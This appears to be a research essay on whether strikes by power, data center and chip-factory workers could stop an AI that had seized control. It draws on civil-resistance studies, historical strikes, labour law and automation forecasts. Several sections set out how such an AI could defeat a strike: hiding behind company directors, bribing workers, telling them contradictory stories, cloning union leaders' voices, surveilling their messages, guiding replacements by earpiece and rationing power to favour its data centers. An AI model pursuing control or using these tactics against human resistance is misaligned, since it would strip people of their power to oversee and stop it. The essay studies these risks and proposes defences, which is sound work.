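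Cooperation in Sharp's sense doesn't require approval. A technician who replaces a server without knowing that an AI wrote the work order is still cooperating. An AI could lose almost everyone's support and still stay in control if the few people it needed kept coming to work.

Sharp thinks isolated people can rarely resist, because a ruler can deal with them one by one. He expects resistance to come from organizations that can act independently, such as unions, churches and towns. Such organizations matter even more against an AI, which could talk to every worker separately at the same time.

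### How often civil resistance succeeds

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared a century of violent and nonviolent campaigns in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) and concluded that the nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often. Chenoweth updated the comparison in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), which covers 565 finished campaigns since 1900 to remove a country's leaders or win independence. About 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded within a year of their peak, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

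Both kinds of campaign have done worse since 2010, with success rates below 34% for nonviolent campaigns and 8% for violent ones. Chenoweth attributes this more to changes in the movements than to governments becoming cleverer. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Recent movements have also relied too much on marches and too little on general strikes, which disrupt the economy more. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports, based on Chenoweth's research, that strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more than huge demonstrations do.

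Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab gives a bleaker figure, finding that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have lost since 2010. The lab may be counting a narrower or more recent group of movements, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalyzed the data behind the original comparison and found that the book misreported some results in ways that favored nonviolence. Other results did not hold after modest changes to the statistical models. Crabtree and Holbein argue that the data show no clear and general advantage for nonviolence, but they don't argue that it backfires.

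*Striking it Free?* (2017), which is more relevant to strikes, finds that campaigns with national trade unions on their side were more likely to succeed in the short term and less likely to fail. Larger campaigns also succeeded more often, but size was not reliably linked to failure. Unions may prefer to join campaigns that are already winning, so their real effect could be smaller than it looks.

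None of these rates can be used as the odds that a strike against an AI would succeed. Chenoweth explains that large movements win partly by persuading soldiers, officials and business owners to change sides. Copies of an AI presumably wouldn't desert it, although human guards might.

### Recognizing the AI and agreeing to stop it

For a strike to work, workers would have to recognize that an AI was in control, agree that it should be stopped, coordinate, go without pay and hold out while the public lost power. If 80% of the remaining workers completed each of these five steps, only a third would end up on strike (0.8^5 = 0.33). A nuclear plant that has 100 qualified workers and needs between 14 and 24 of them could then keep running easily. To leave it short of staff, about 95–97% would have to complete each step. These estimates treat every decision as independent, but workers watch what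 their colleagues do, so turnout could rise or collapse quickly.

In 1920 the workers could see the soldiers, and all of Berlin's printers went on strike within an hour of troops occupying the offices of two newspapers. An AI that left a company's directors in place and gave orders in their names might never do anything so visible, and anyone who claimed that it was in charge would sound like a conspiracy theorist.

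The AI could also be good at talking workers out of striking. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4, now an old model, reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average. The effect lasted at least two months. It might be harder to talk people out of a true belief if they had good evidence for it.

But workers might go on strike without knowing that an AI was in control. They could already be striking over job losses or unsafe orders when they found out, and their demands could then change. Iranian oil workers first demanded better pay and housing, and later demanded that the shah go.

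Even workers who knew might not agree that the AI should be stopped. American unions already disagree about data centers. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) reports that a federation of 14 building trades unions made deals that year with Meta, BlackRock and OpenAI, which will fund union apprenticeships and hire more union members for data center projects. Data centers now provide 60% of the work for one electricians' local in Columbus, Ohio. Unions of office workers, flight attendants and nurses want to limit data centers, mostly because they expect employers to use AI for surveillance, automation and breaking unions.

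The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, took a position in between. In June its convention approved a resolution that recognized the threats AI poses to workers but held that "responsible data center growth" was possible with union labor. Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), an essay by the veteran organizer Stephen Lerner, urges unions to side with data center opponents.

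Union leaders' positions may not predict what their members would do. Labor Notes interviewed members of nine locals that build data centers and found a lot of anger about working conditions and the loss of union power. Two of the members used pseudonyms because their officers didn't want members to criticize the projects in public.

Many other Americans are hostile to data centers too. In a national survey, 75% opposed new ones in their own county, and voters in November passed 45 of 46 ballot measures to restrict them. But opponents were mostly worried about electricity bills, water, pollution and jobs, and voting against a data center is much easier than striking. Construction workers can only delay new sites. A strike to stop existing sites would depend on the people who run and repair them, and there is much less evidence about their views.

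People who work around AI companies are willing to strike over pay. KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) reports that thousands of agency guards at technology companies' offices in California walked out on September 18 to demand a path to a $30 minimum wage and better benefits. Jones's *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage* (2026) adds that the guards also complained of poor training and understaffing.

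The guards' demands were not about AI, so their strike is weak evidence that they would strike against an AI. The union announced the walkout three days in advance, after months of talks with 15 employers, so an AI would have had plenty of warning and could have tried to settle with only some of the employers' guards.

### Organizing, going without pay and holding out

An AI that ran a company could read every message on the company's network and perhaps many private ones. Chenoweth points out that organizing online makes it easy to gather a crowd but also makes surveillance easier. Governments have learned to infiltrate movements, divide them and provoke them into violence, and an AI could do the same with many false identities at once.

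Workers can avoid much of this by organizing in person, as Iran's strike committees did in 1978. In 1920 the call to strike spread through Germany while no newspapers were appearing in Berlin, and thousands of Berliners stopped work before they heard it. But the German unions already existed. In the United States, Lerner writes, unions represented 80% of construction workers at the end of the Second World War and now represent only 11% of building trades workers. Organizing a workplace from nothing takes time, and workers who had just discovered a takeover might not have enough.

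Strikers also lose their pay, and the economist Mancur Olson argued that anyone who keeps working through a strike earns at least as much as before. British miners still stayed out for almost a year in 1984–85, although Olson's reasoning implies that hardly anyone should strike. Strike funds, help from neighbors and the shame of crossing a picket line all reduce the incentive to keep working. Workers who thought an AI might kill them once it no longer needed them would have a stronger reason than most strikers to give up their wages.

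Holding out may be the hardest part, because strikers' own families lose heat and light. But many people in Britain in 1972 and Northern Ireland in 1974 blamed the government for the power cuts. Strikers could ease the hardship by keeping the strike short or restoring part of the supply.

Strikers would also have to agree on when to stop. In Germany, many workers stayed on strike after Kapp resigned because they wanted the restored government to remove more of the coup's supporters or to bring in socialism. The government then sent the army against workers who had just saved it. People who united against an AI might split in the same way before they had ended its control.

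### How an AI could break the strike

An AI's simplest response to a strike would be to pay people more. At a data center like Meta's in El Paso, it could offer 300 workers $1 million each, a total of 3% of what the site cost, and it would need only some of them to accept. But workers would have to trust the offer, and an AI could promise them a comfortable life and break the promise as soon as robots could do their jobs.

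Persuasion would cost even less. An AI could tell one worker that the rumors were false, another that its rule would cure diseases, and a third that everyone else on the shift had already gone back. Workers would notice the contradictions if they compared notes, but they would be less likely to compare notes without regular meetings.

Impersonation could do more damage. An AI might copy a union leader's voice to call off a strike, or announce so many false strikes that people stopped responding to real ones. A union could protect itself by agreeing beforehand that only a vote at a physical meeting can start or end a strike. This would delay the strike but make it much harder to end by fraud.

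Employers have long used replacement workers to defeat strikes. Isaac, McKane and Jacobs studied more than 4,500 American strikes between 1881 and 1886 for *Pitting the Working Class against Itself* (2022), and found that the use of replacements predicted a strike's outcome better than anything else they measured. Strikers needed unity, but it was not enough, because employers could bring in replacements from the surrounding town or from farther away. How a city policed strikes also affected how much difference the replacements made.

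Many employers in the 1880s could probably find new workers more easily than a power company can find control room operators today. In Northern Ireland even the army couldn't replace power station crews. Con Edison managed for almost a month in 2012, but it relied on managers and retirees who already knew the network. An AI would probably start with managers, retirees, contractors and equipment makers' engineers, and might guide less skilled replacements through earpieces.

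Soldiers would be more useful for guarding sites and intimidating strikers than for running turbines, and they would help only if they obeyed orders. Kapp's troops began to desert him within days, but they knew whom they were serving. Soldiers who received orders from a lawful government might not realize that an AI had written those orders.

### When the strike is illegal

In many countries power workers would break the law by striking. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labor standards, accepts that governments may ban strikes in essential services, meaning those whose interruption would endanger people's life, safety or health. Its Committee on Freedom of Association includes electricity, water and hospitals, and expects workers who lose the right to strike to get quick and impartial arbitration. Chip factories would not normally count as essential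 services. But the committee doesn't protect purely political strikes, and a court could easily see a strike against an AI-controlled government as political.

American law is a little more permissive. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, the president can ask a federal court to suspend a strike that affects all or much of an industry and would endanger national health or safety. The suspension can last up to 80 days, while mediators seek a settlement and workers vote on the employer's last offer. Workers may then strike. George W. Bush used this power in 2002 to reopen West Coast ports after a lockout. South Korea's emergency adjustment stops a strike for only 30 days.

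Eighty days could help an AI a lot. If the trend estimated from Epoch AI's figures holds, chipmakers would deliver about 12 million H100-equivalents in the first 80 days of 2027, increasing the world's total by almost a quarter. The AI could also use the time to fill its coal yards and train replacement workers.

Even under an injunction, workers could still resign, because the Taft-Hartley Act says that no court may compel an individual employee to work without consent. Workers may also defy the law. In South Africa, Eskom's workers won a 7% raise in 2022 with a strike that was illegal from the start. Workers who were sure that an AI had taken over would probably ignore a court order. The order would have more influence in the early days, when most workers were unsure and it seemed to come from an ordinary judge.

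### Who loses power first

During a strike in Berlin in 1920, most of the districts without power were the strikers' own. The artist Käthe Kollwitz wrote in her diary, translated in German History in Documents and Images, that the western districts had electric light on the third day of the strike while her working-class neighborhood was completely dark. A volunteer corps, which included students and schoolchildren, kept the lights on in the west. The government had created the corps in 1919 to run essential services during strikes.

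When grid operators ration electricity, they normally try to spare hospitals and emergency services and share the cuts among other customers. Britain put households ahead of most businesses in 1974. A 2025 Texas law requires new data centers and other very large customers to be ready to cut their use in a grid emergency. An AI in control of the grid could instead supply data centers before homes and hospitals.

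The order matters far more to the AI than to the public. Suppose data centers use 5% of a country's electricity and a strike cuts the supply by 30%.

| Who loses power first | Cut to data centers | Cut to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 100% | 26% |
| Nobody (equal cuts) | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone else | 0% | 32% |

Cutting off data centers first would take all of the AI's supply and 26% of the public's, while cutting them off last would take none of the AI's and 32% of the public's. Backup generators would delay the effect on the data centers, but the comparison still suggests that control of rationing can matter more than the number of strikers. Power workers who kept working but refused to put an AI's machines ahead of homes might deny it more electricity than a walkout would, and do much less harm.

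### Hospitals and households

Exemptions for essential services are hard to maintain. The German unions exempted hospitals and waterworks from the general strike, but Berlin lost its water anyway, perhaps because the waterworks needed electricity. By March 22, five days after Kapp resigned, Kollwitz wrote that working-class districts had no light, coal or transportation, and that the street pumps were gradually failing. Her husband, a doctor, was desperate about what the food shortages would do to children.

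Modern cities depend on electricity even more. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power. Most of the victims died of cold. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel. Patients who use ventilators or dialysis machines at home may have only a battery as backup.

Workers who went on strike whenever they expected it to save more lives than it took would have to strike on almost any rumor that an AI was going to kill everyone, and would cause many deaths for nothing. Suppose a national power strike would cause 1,000 deaths in a country of 50 million people. On average it would save more lives than it took if there were more than a 1 in 50,000 chance both that the AI was going to kill them all and that the strike would prevent it. Anyone able to fake a convincing rumor could then cause a blackout.

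It would be more reasonable to start with action that hurts the public less, such as a walkout by data center technicians, and to demand much stronger evidence before cutting power to homes. If the alarm proved false, the technicians could go back to work, and most people would have lost little. Power workers could also restore the supply, but patients who died during the outage would have had no say in the decision.

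## How fast is automation removing the need for these workers?

Automation has taken over most of the minute-to-minute work at hydroelectric, wind and solar plants, but people still do most of the repairs at those plants and in data centers and chip factories. Samsung reportedly aims to run its chip factories without people by 2030, though so far it has shown more software than robots. Even without robots, an AI might be able to replace strikers by talking unskilled workers through their jobs.

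### From coal to oil

Energy workers began to lose their power to stop supply long before AI existed. *Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) argues that coal gave workers a new kind of political power in the late 19th century, because a country's energy moved along a few narrow routes from the mines through railways and ports to the cities. Large numbers of miners, railway workers and dockers worked at the junctions, where they could slow or stop the flow. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for major industries.

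Oil was harder for strikers to stop than coal. Underground pressure pushes oil to the surface, so producing it takes fewer workers than producing the same amount of energy from coal, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace railways. Tankers carry oil cheaply across oceans, and if a strike closed one field, they could load at another. According to Mitchell, American planners used scarce steel and Marshall Plan money after the Second World War to bring Middle Eastern oil to Western Europe, partly to weaken its coal miners.

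The main criticism comes from Jafari, a historian of the Iranian oil strikes, in *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019). He doubts that the physical properties of oil keep workers from mobilizing, because the strikes of 1978–79 were so large and did so much to create a rival government. He adds that the same workers failed to build an independent organization, and that ideology and organization, as well as physical infrastructure, are needed to explain why.

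Mitchell grants that oil workers had power of their own. He describes a two-week stoppage in Iraq in 1948 that ended after the company surrounded the strikers with machine guns and cut off their food. The Iranian strike also fits part of his argument, since it cut the country's output by 93% but other producers made up for much of the loss abroad. Oil workers could evidently paralyze their own country, but they had a much harder time depriving a distant customer, and an AI with data centers in several countries would be that kind of customer.

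Coal workers have also lost leverage. Energy Humanities' *Carbon Democracy*, a later essay on Mitchell's work, raises the question of which choke points remain in an age of surface mines and mile-long coal trains. British miners no longer have any, though robots had little to do with that loss. Coal supplied over 80% of the country's electricity just before the 1984–85 strike, but the last deep mine closed in 2015 and the last coal-fired power station in 2024.

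Some of an AI's supplies are like oil in that they can be rerouted around a strike. An operator can move computing work from one data center to another, and a large grid can draw on many plants. AI chips are still harder to reroute, as coal was, because they pass through a handful of factories in Taiwan and South Korea that nobody could quickly replace.

### What already runs without people

Companies have put much less automation to work than their announcements suggest.

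| | In use | In trials or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants | Remote control of many hydroelectric, wind, solar and battery sites | More solar and batteries, which made up 81% of the capacity planned in the US for 2025 |
| Grid control rooms | Automatic balancing of supply and demand | AI that sorts through outage reports (California pilot, 2025) |
| Data centers | Software that swaps in spare servers; patrol robots at a few sites | Robots that handle and clean network connectors (prototypes, 2024) |
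| Chip factories | Machines that carry and process wafers; data sharing between Samsung and over 60 suppliers | Robots for the remaining manual work; Samsung factories without people by 2030 |

Engineers have run hydroelectric plants by remote control for decades, and operators hundreds of miles away can monitor wind farms, solar farms and batteries. People still visit to inspect and repair them. Such sites are spreading quickly. In February 2025, the US Energy Information Administration expected developers to add 63 GW of generating capacity that year, mostly solar panels and batteries. A country that builds these instead of coal plants no longer needs workers to unload coal and clear ash, even if it never automates those jobs. Nuclear plants have changed much less, and American rules still require a licensed crew on every shift.

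On the grid, automatic equipment has long adjusted the output of power plants every few seconds. AI is newer there and does less. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator would try out Genie, software that searches outage reports for details that engineers had been collecting by hand. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, had announced a project with Google that April to speed up the processing of requests to connect new plants. Neither project replaces the people who decide what to do in an emergency. That group is already small, since a few dozen volunteers were enough to run New York's control rooms through the spring of 2020.

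In data centers, software is well ahead of robots. Meta's software already takes faulty servers out of service, but the robots in use mostly do inspections. The operator Novva has used robot dogs to patrol its campus in Utah. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described prototype robots that could handle and clean network connectors, a fairly repetitive repair. Repairing a pump or a switchboard varies more from case to case, and robots are probably further from doing it.

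Designers can also try to make repairs unnecessary. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with more than 850 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. The servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land. Microsoft attributed this partly to the dry nitrogen inside and partly to the absence of people bumping into things. The experiment may be the closest anyone has come to testing a data center without technicians, but it is weak evidence about large AI data centers because it used ordinary servers in unusually gentle conditions. Microsoft has since dropped the project.

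### Samsung's plan for 2030

Samsung (2026) announced on March 1 that it would turn all its factories into "AI-driven factories" by 2030, but it did not commit to removing workers. AI agents would handle quality control, production and logistics. Robots, some of them humanoid, would gradually start to run production lines, carry materials and assemble products.

The South Korean newspaper ETNews reported on June 16 that Samsung aims to make its chip factories 100% unmanned in 2030. The article, Park (2026), *Samsung Electronics to Create a Data-Sharing Ecosystem With Suppliers*, was mainly about DSEP, a platform through which Samsung shares some of its manufacturing data with suppliers and feeds the results into AI models. More than 60 companies, mostly equipment makers, had already joined.

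Less than four weeks after Samsung's bonus deal with its union, several foreign outlets presented the platform as the company's revenge. Saleem, in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, credits ETNews for the details of the platform but makes the point about the union in his own words. Xu, in *After Yielding to the Union on Bonuses, Samsung Bets on Unmanned AI Factories by 2030*, attributes that point to the market without naming anyone who holds this view. In Taiwan, TechNews (2026) used a headline about strikes no longer having Samsung by the throat, and credited another Korean newspaper, the Chosun Ilbo, for the facts about the platform.

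Park's article gives more ordinary aims, namely catching more defects, getting a steadier share of good chips from each wafer and raising productivity. DIGITIMES's *Samsung said to open fab data to suppliers in AI factory push* also traces the story to ETNews, which cited unnamed industry sources. Writers abroad seem to have added the union motive.

The dates don't fit either, because Samsung's plan is older than the dispute. Shilov's earlier report, *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*, gave the same target, again citing ETNews. Samsung was then developing small sensors to monitor the plasma that etches and cleans wafers. Shilov put the investment at tens of millions of won, which is less than $100,000, so either the figure is a mistake or the work had barely begun. The Asia Business Daily (2024) reported that in March 2024, four months before Samsung's workers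 first went on strike, the company said it would build digital twins (virtual copies) of its chip factories by 2030. In 2025, NVIDIA announced that its software would help Samsung predict breakdowns and automate its fabs.

If Samsung's factories ran without people, the union would have nobody to call out on strike, whatever the company's reasons for automating. The dispute may well have given managers another reason to automate faster.

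Samsung's chip factories still need human workers. On March 17, 2026, an executive showed a video in which a wheeled robot brings parts to a faulty machine and a humanoid robot takes the parts and inspects the machine. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) describes this as part of a roadmap. The executive also said that Samsung had built an AI system that diagnoses faults and starts to deal with them, and that the new approach cuts the time to recover production to about a third. In November, ETNews reported that the chip division had set up a robotics team to automate work still done by hand (Lee Ho-gil, 2026, *Samsung Forms Robot Team for Unmanned Chip Factories*). Samsung formed the team about four years before its deadline, so it probably has a lot of that work left to automate.

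Its rival SK hynix has similar plans. Eastmoney's *Is the "Unmanned Fab" Coming?* (2026) reports that the company will use NVIDIA's software to build a digital twin and make its factories more autonomous.

The data platform may affect strikes sooner than the humanoids do. Saleem explains that equipment makers can now diagnose some faults from the data instead of sending a technician. Someone still has to replace the faulty part, but that takes less skill than identifying it. The visiting engineers who service chipmaking machines have a lot of positional power, and remote diagnosis would reduce it.

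### Nine tasks out of ten

Suppose a plant needs ten tasks done to keep running, with ten workers on each, and machines take over nine of the tasks. Only ten of the 100 workers remain, but the plant still stops if they all walk out.

If the plant can run only as fast as its slowest task, its output is

*Q* = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*₁₀),

where each *s* is the speed of one task as a fraction of normal. Machines keep nine tasks at 1, the strike puts the tenth at 0, and output is 0. If a clumsy robot could do the tenth task at 20% of normal speed, output would be 0.2 and the strike would remove 80%. Once the robot worked at full speed, the strike would remove nothing. Workers could therefore keep all their power to stop the plant through years of automation and then lose it quickly.

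In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra names three milestones in automation. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can first produce anything at all in it without people, "parity" when removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the work up. A complete strike before adequacy would eventually stop all production. Between adequacy and supremacy it would only reduce output, and after supremacy it would increase output.

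Suppose a plant earns $100 million a year and has 100 workers spread evenly across ten tasks. If automation takes over nine of those tasks, each of the ten remaining workers may be worth more to the plant until the tenth is automated too. The plant's earnings per worker would rise from $1 million to $10 million, and the operator couldn't move colleagues over from the other nine tasks to cover for strikers, because those colleagues would have left.

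Workers can keep much of their bargaining power after mechanization, as American dockworkers have. Shipping containers eliminated most loading by hand, but in October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a raise of about 62% over six years. Their contract also limits further automation.

Automation also weakens strikes, because a smaller workforce is easier to replace or buy off. Suppose each task in the example has ten workers and needs at least three, workers can't cover other tasks, and each worker decides independently whether to strike. A task then stops if at least eight of its workers join. If the probability of that is *p*, a strike stops a plant with ten manual tasks with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, because stopping any one task stops the plant. With one manual task left, the probability is *p*.

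| Chance that each worker joins | Strike stops the plant with ten manual tasks | Strike stops the plant with one manual task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 5% |
| 70% | 99% | 38% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 93% |

Automation raises the level of support the strike needs from moderate to nearly unanimous. But ten people who know each other well might find it easier to agree than the table implies, and harder to break ranks.

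An ordinary employer would probably notice the remaining workers' wage demands most. An AI that cared little about money might care more that it had to win over only three people instead of 30.

This stage could last a long time, though Cotra and Lee disagree in *Asterisk* about how soon it would end. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job, hire a person for the rest and then expand production. The number of workers might therefore not fall as fast as their share of the work.

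### Unskilled workers with earpieces

The last task that still needs people protects strikers from being replaced only while it is hard to learn. A replacement could wear a camera and an earpiece while an AI watches the work and explains what to do next. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra thinks it might take only thousands of people if robots did most of the physical work, while Lee expects it to take tens of millions.

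Strikers have often relied on the scarcity of their skills. In Northern Ireland in 1974, the government had soldiers but nobody who could tell them how to run a power station. If a plant needs 24 operators and 100 qualified people live within reach, it is short of staff once 77 of them refuse to work. If an AI could guide any of 100,000 adults in the area through the job, the plant would still have 100 to choose from after 99.9% refused. A successful strike would then need almost everyone in the area to refuse the work, not only the specialists.

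These replacements would be people, so an AI could rely on their hands without first solving the hardest problem in robotics, but it would need to know what to tell them. Replacing a server or closing a valve is fairly easy to explain. Aligning a pump by feel is harder, and in some emergencies a novice would have no time to listen. An AI would probably use novices for the simpler jobs and save its few willing specialists for the rest, so those specialists could cover much more work.

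Many of these replacements might not realize that an AI was giving them orders. A company could introduce the earpieces as a training aid, and new employees would have little reason to ask whether a manager or an AI had decided how the plant should run.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, meaning it could maintain and multiply itself with no humans alive. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

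Their first disagreement is about hands. Lee points out that a human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. This is much harder for robots than dancing. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that we don't yet have the sensors to collect the data robots would need to learn touch. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use lasers as well as cameras. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

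Repair may be the stronger objection. A human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is no bargain. Cotra suggests that if production of good enough robots were doubling every year, we should expect the trend to continue. Suppose factories make 10,000 this year, roughly the current rate she mentions, and double their output annually. Over ten years they would make

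10,000 × (2^10 − 1) = 10.2 million.

If all the robots lasted, their number would approach the tens of millions of people Cotra guesses AI depends on now. If each lasted a year, only about 5 million would be working at the end of the decade, and if each lasted a week, about 100,000 would be. Durability matters as much as the doubling, and production figures alone don't show how long robots last.

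Lee also distrusts forecasts of smooth progress for machines that work in the physical world. Six years before the discussion, he wrote about Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere but still haven't. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases a decade ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take. An AI that needed robots to do every repair could face the same kind of delay.

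Lee and Cotra disagree about how hard it would be to automate tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced workers rarely write down, and about how much incentive fabs have to try. Lee doubts that fabs would gain much by replacing people, because machines already do most of the routine work and the savings on wages would be limited. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is outpacing what TSMC can make, so anything that helps build and staff more fabs is very valuable. Samsung's behavior supports Cotra on the incentive. An AI could also learn some of what experienced engineers know from data like that on Samsung's platform. It is uncertain whether that would be enough, since a sensor can't record why an engineer distrusted a reading.

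Cotra's timeline depends on software improving first. She expects AI to be able to do AI research alone, if badly, within a couple of years. She expects it to match human researchers a couple of years later and surpass them within another year. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data, and the remaining work would mainly be building and deploying enough robots. That leaves about five of her ten years for the physical work, which seems short if Lee is right about repairs.

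She also takes seriously the possibility that a much more intelligent AI could skip humanoid robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find something that works, but thinks it could take decades.

An AI could outlast a strike long before it was self-sufficient, because it would only need to manage a few months of repairs. Neither forecast therefore gives the date when strikes stop working. Repeating the count of workers that Cotra wants over time would be more useful to anyone planning a strike than either forecast, especially if the count separated specialists from people an AI could guide by earpiece.

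### States that no longer need workers

Strikes could lose their power even if no AI ever seized control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI did the work, brought in the revenue and ran the security forces, a government would lose much less by ignoring its people, and strikes would no longer threaten it. Governments would also find it hard to resist automating these jobs, because a state that kept people in them might fall behind one that didn't.

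The paper compares this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can neglect taxpayers. Mitchell objects to theories of oil states that look only at the money and ignore how people produce and move the oil. In Iran under the shah, for example, the government lived largely on oil revenue but still needed some 81,000 oil workers, who helped to bring it down. A government that lived on AI would likewise depend on the people who kept its data centers and power plants running, until it automated their jobs too.

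Governments can have reasons besides need to treat people well. Norway has a lot of oil money and is still a democracy, so laws and institutions can protect citizens even when a government could partly do without their taxes. But Norway's government still needs people to staff its hospitals, police and army, and there is no example yet of a state that could do without their work as well.

A gradual loss would also be harder to strike against than a takeover. Each step would look like an ordinary decision to save money, and the workers with the most reason to object would be leaving. Unions that wanted to keep their ability to stop an AI would have to bargain over automation while strikes could still be effective, as the dockworkers did to protect their jobs.
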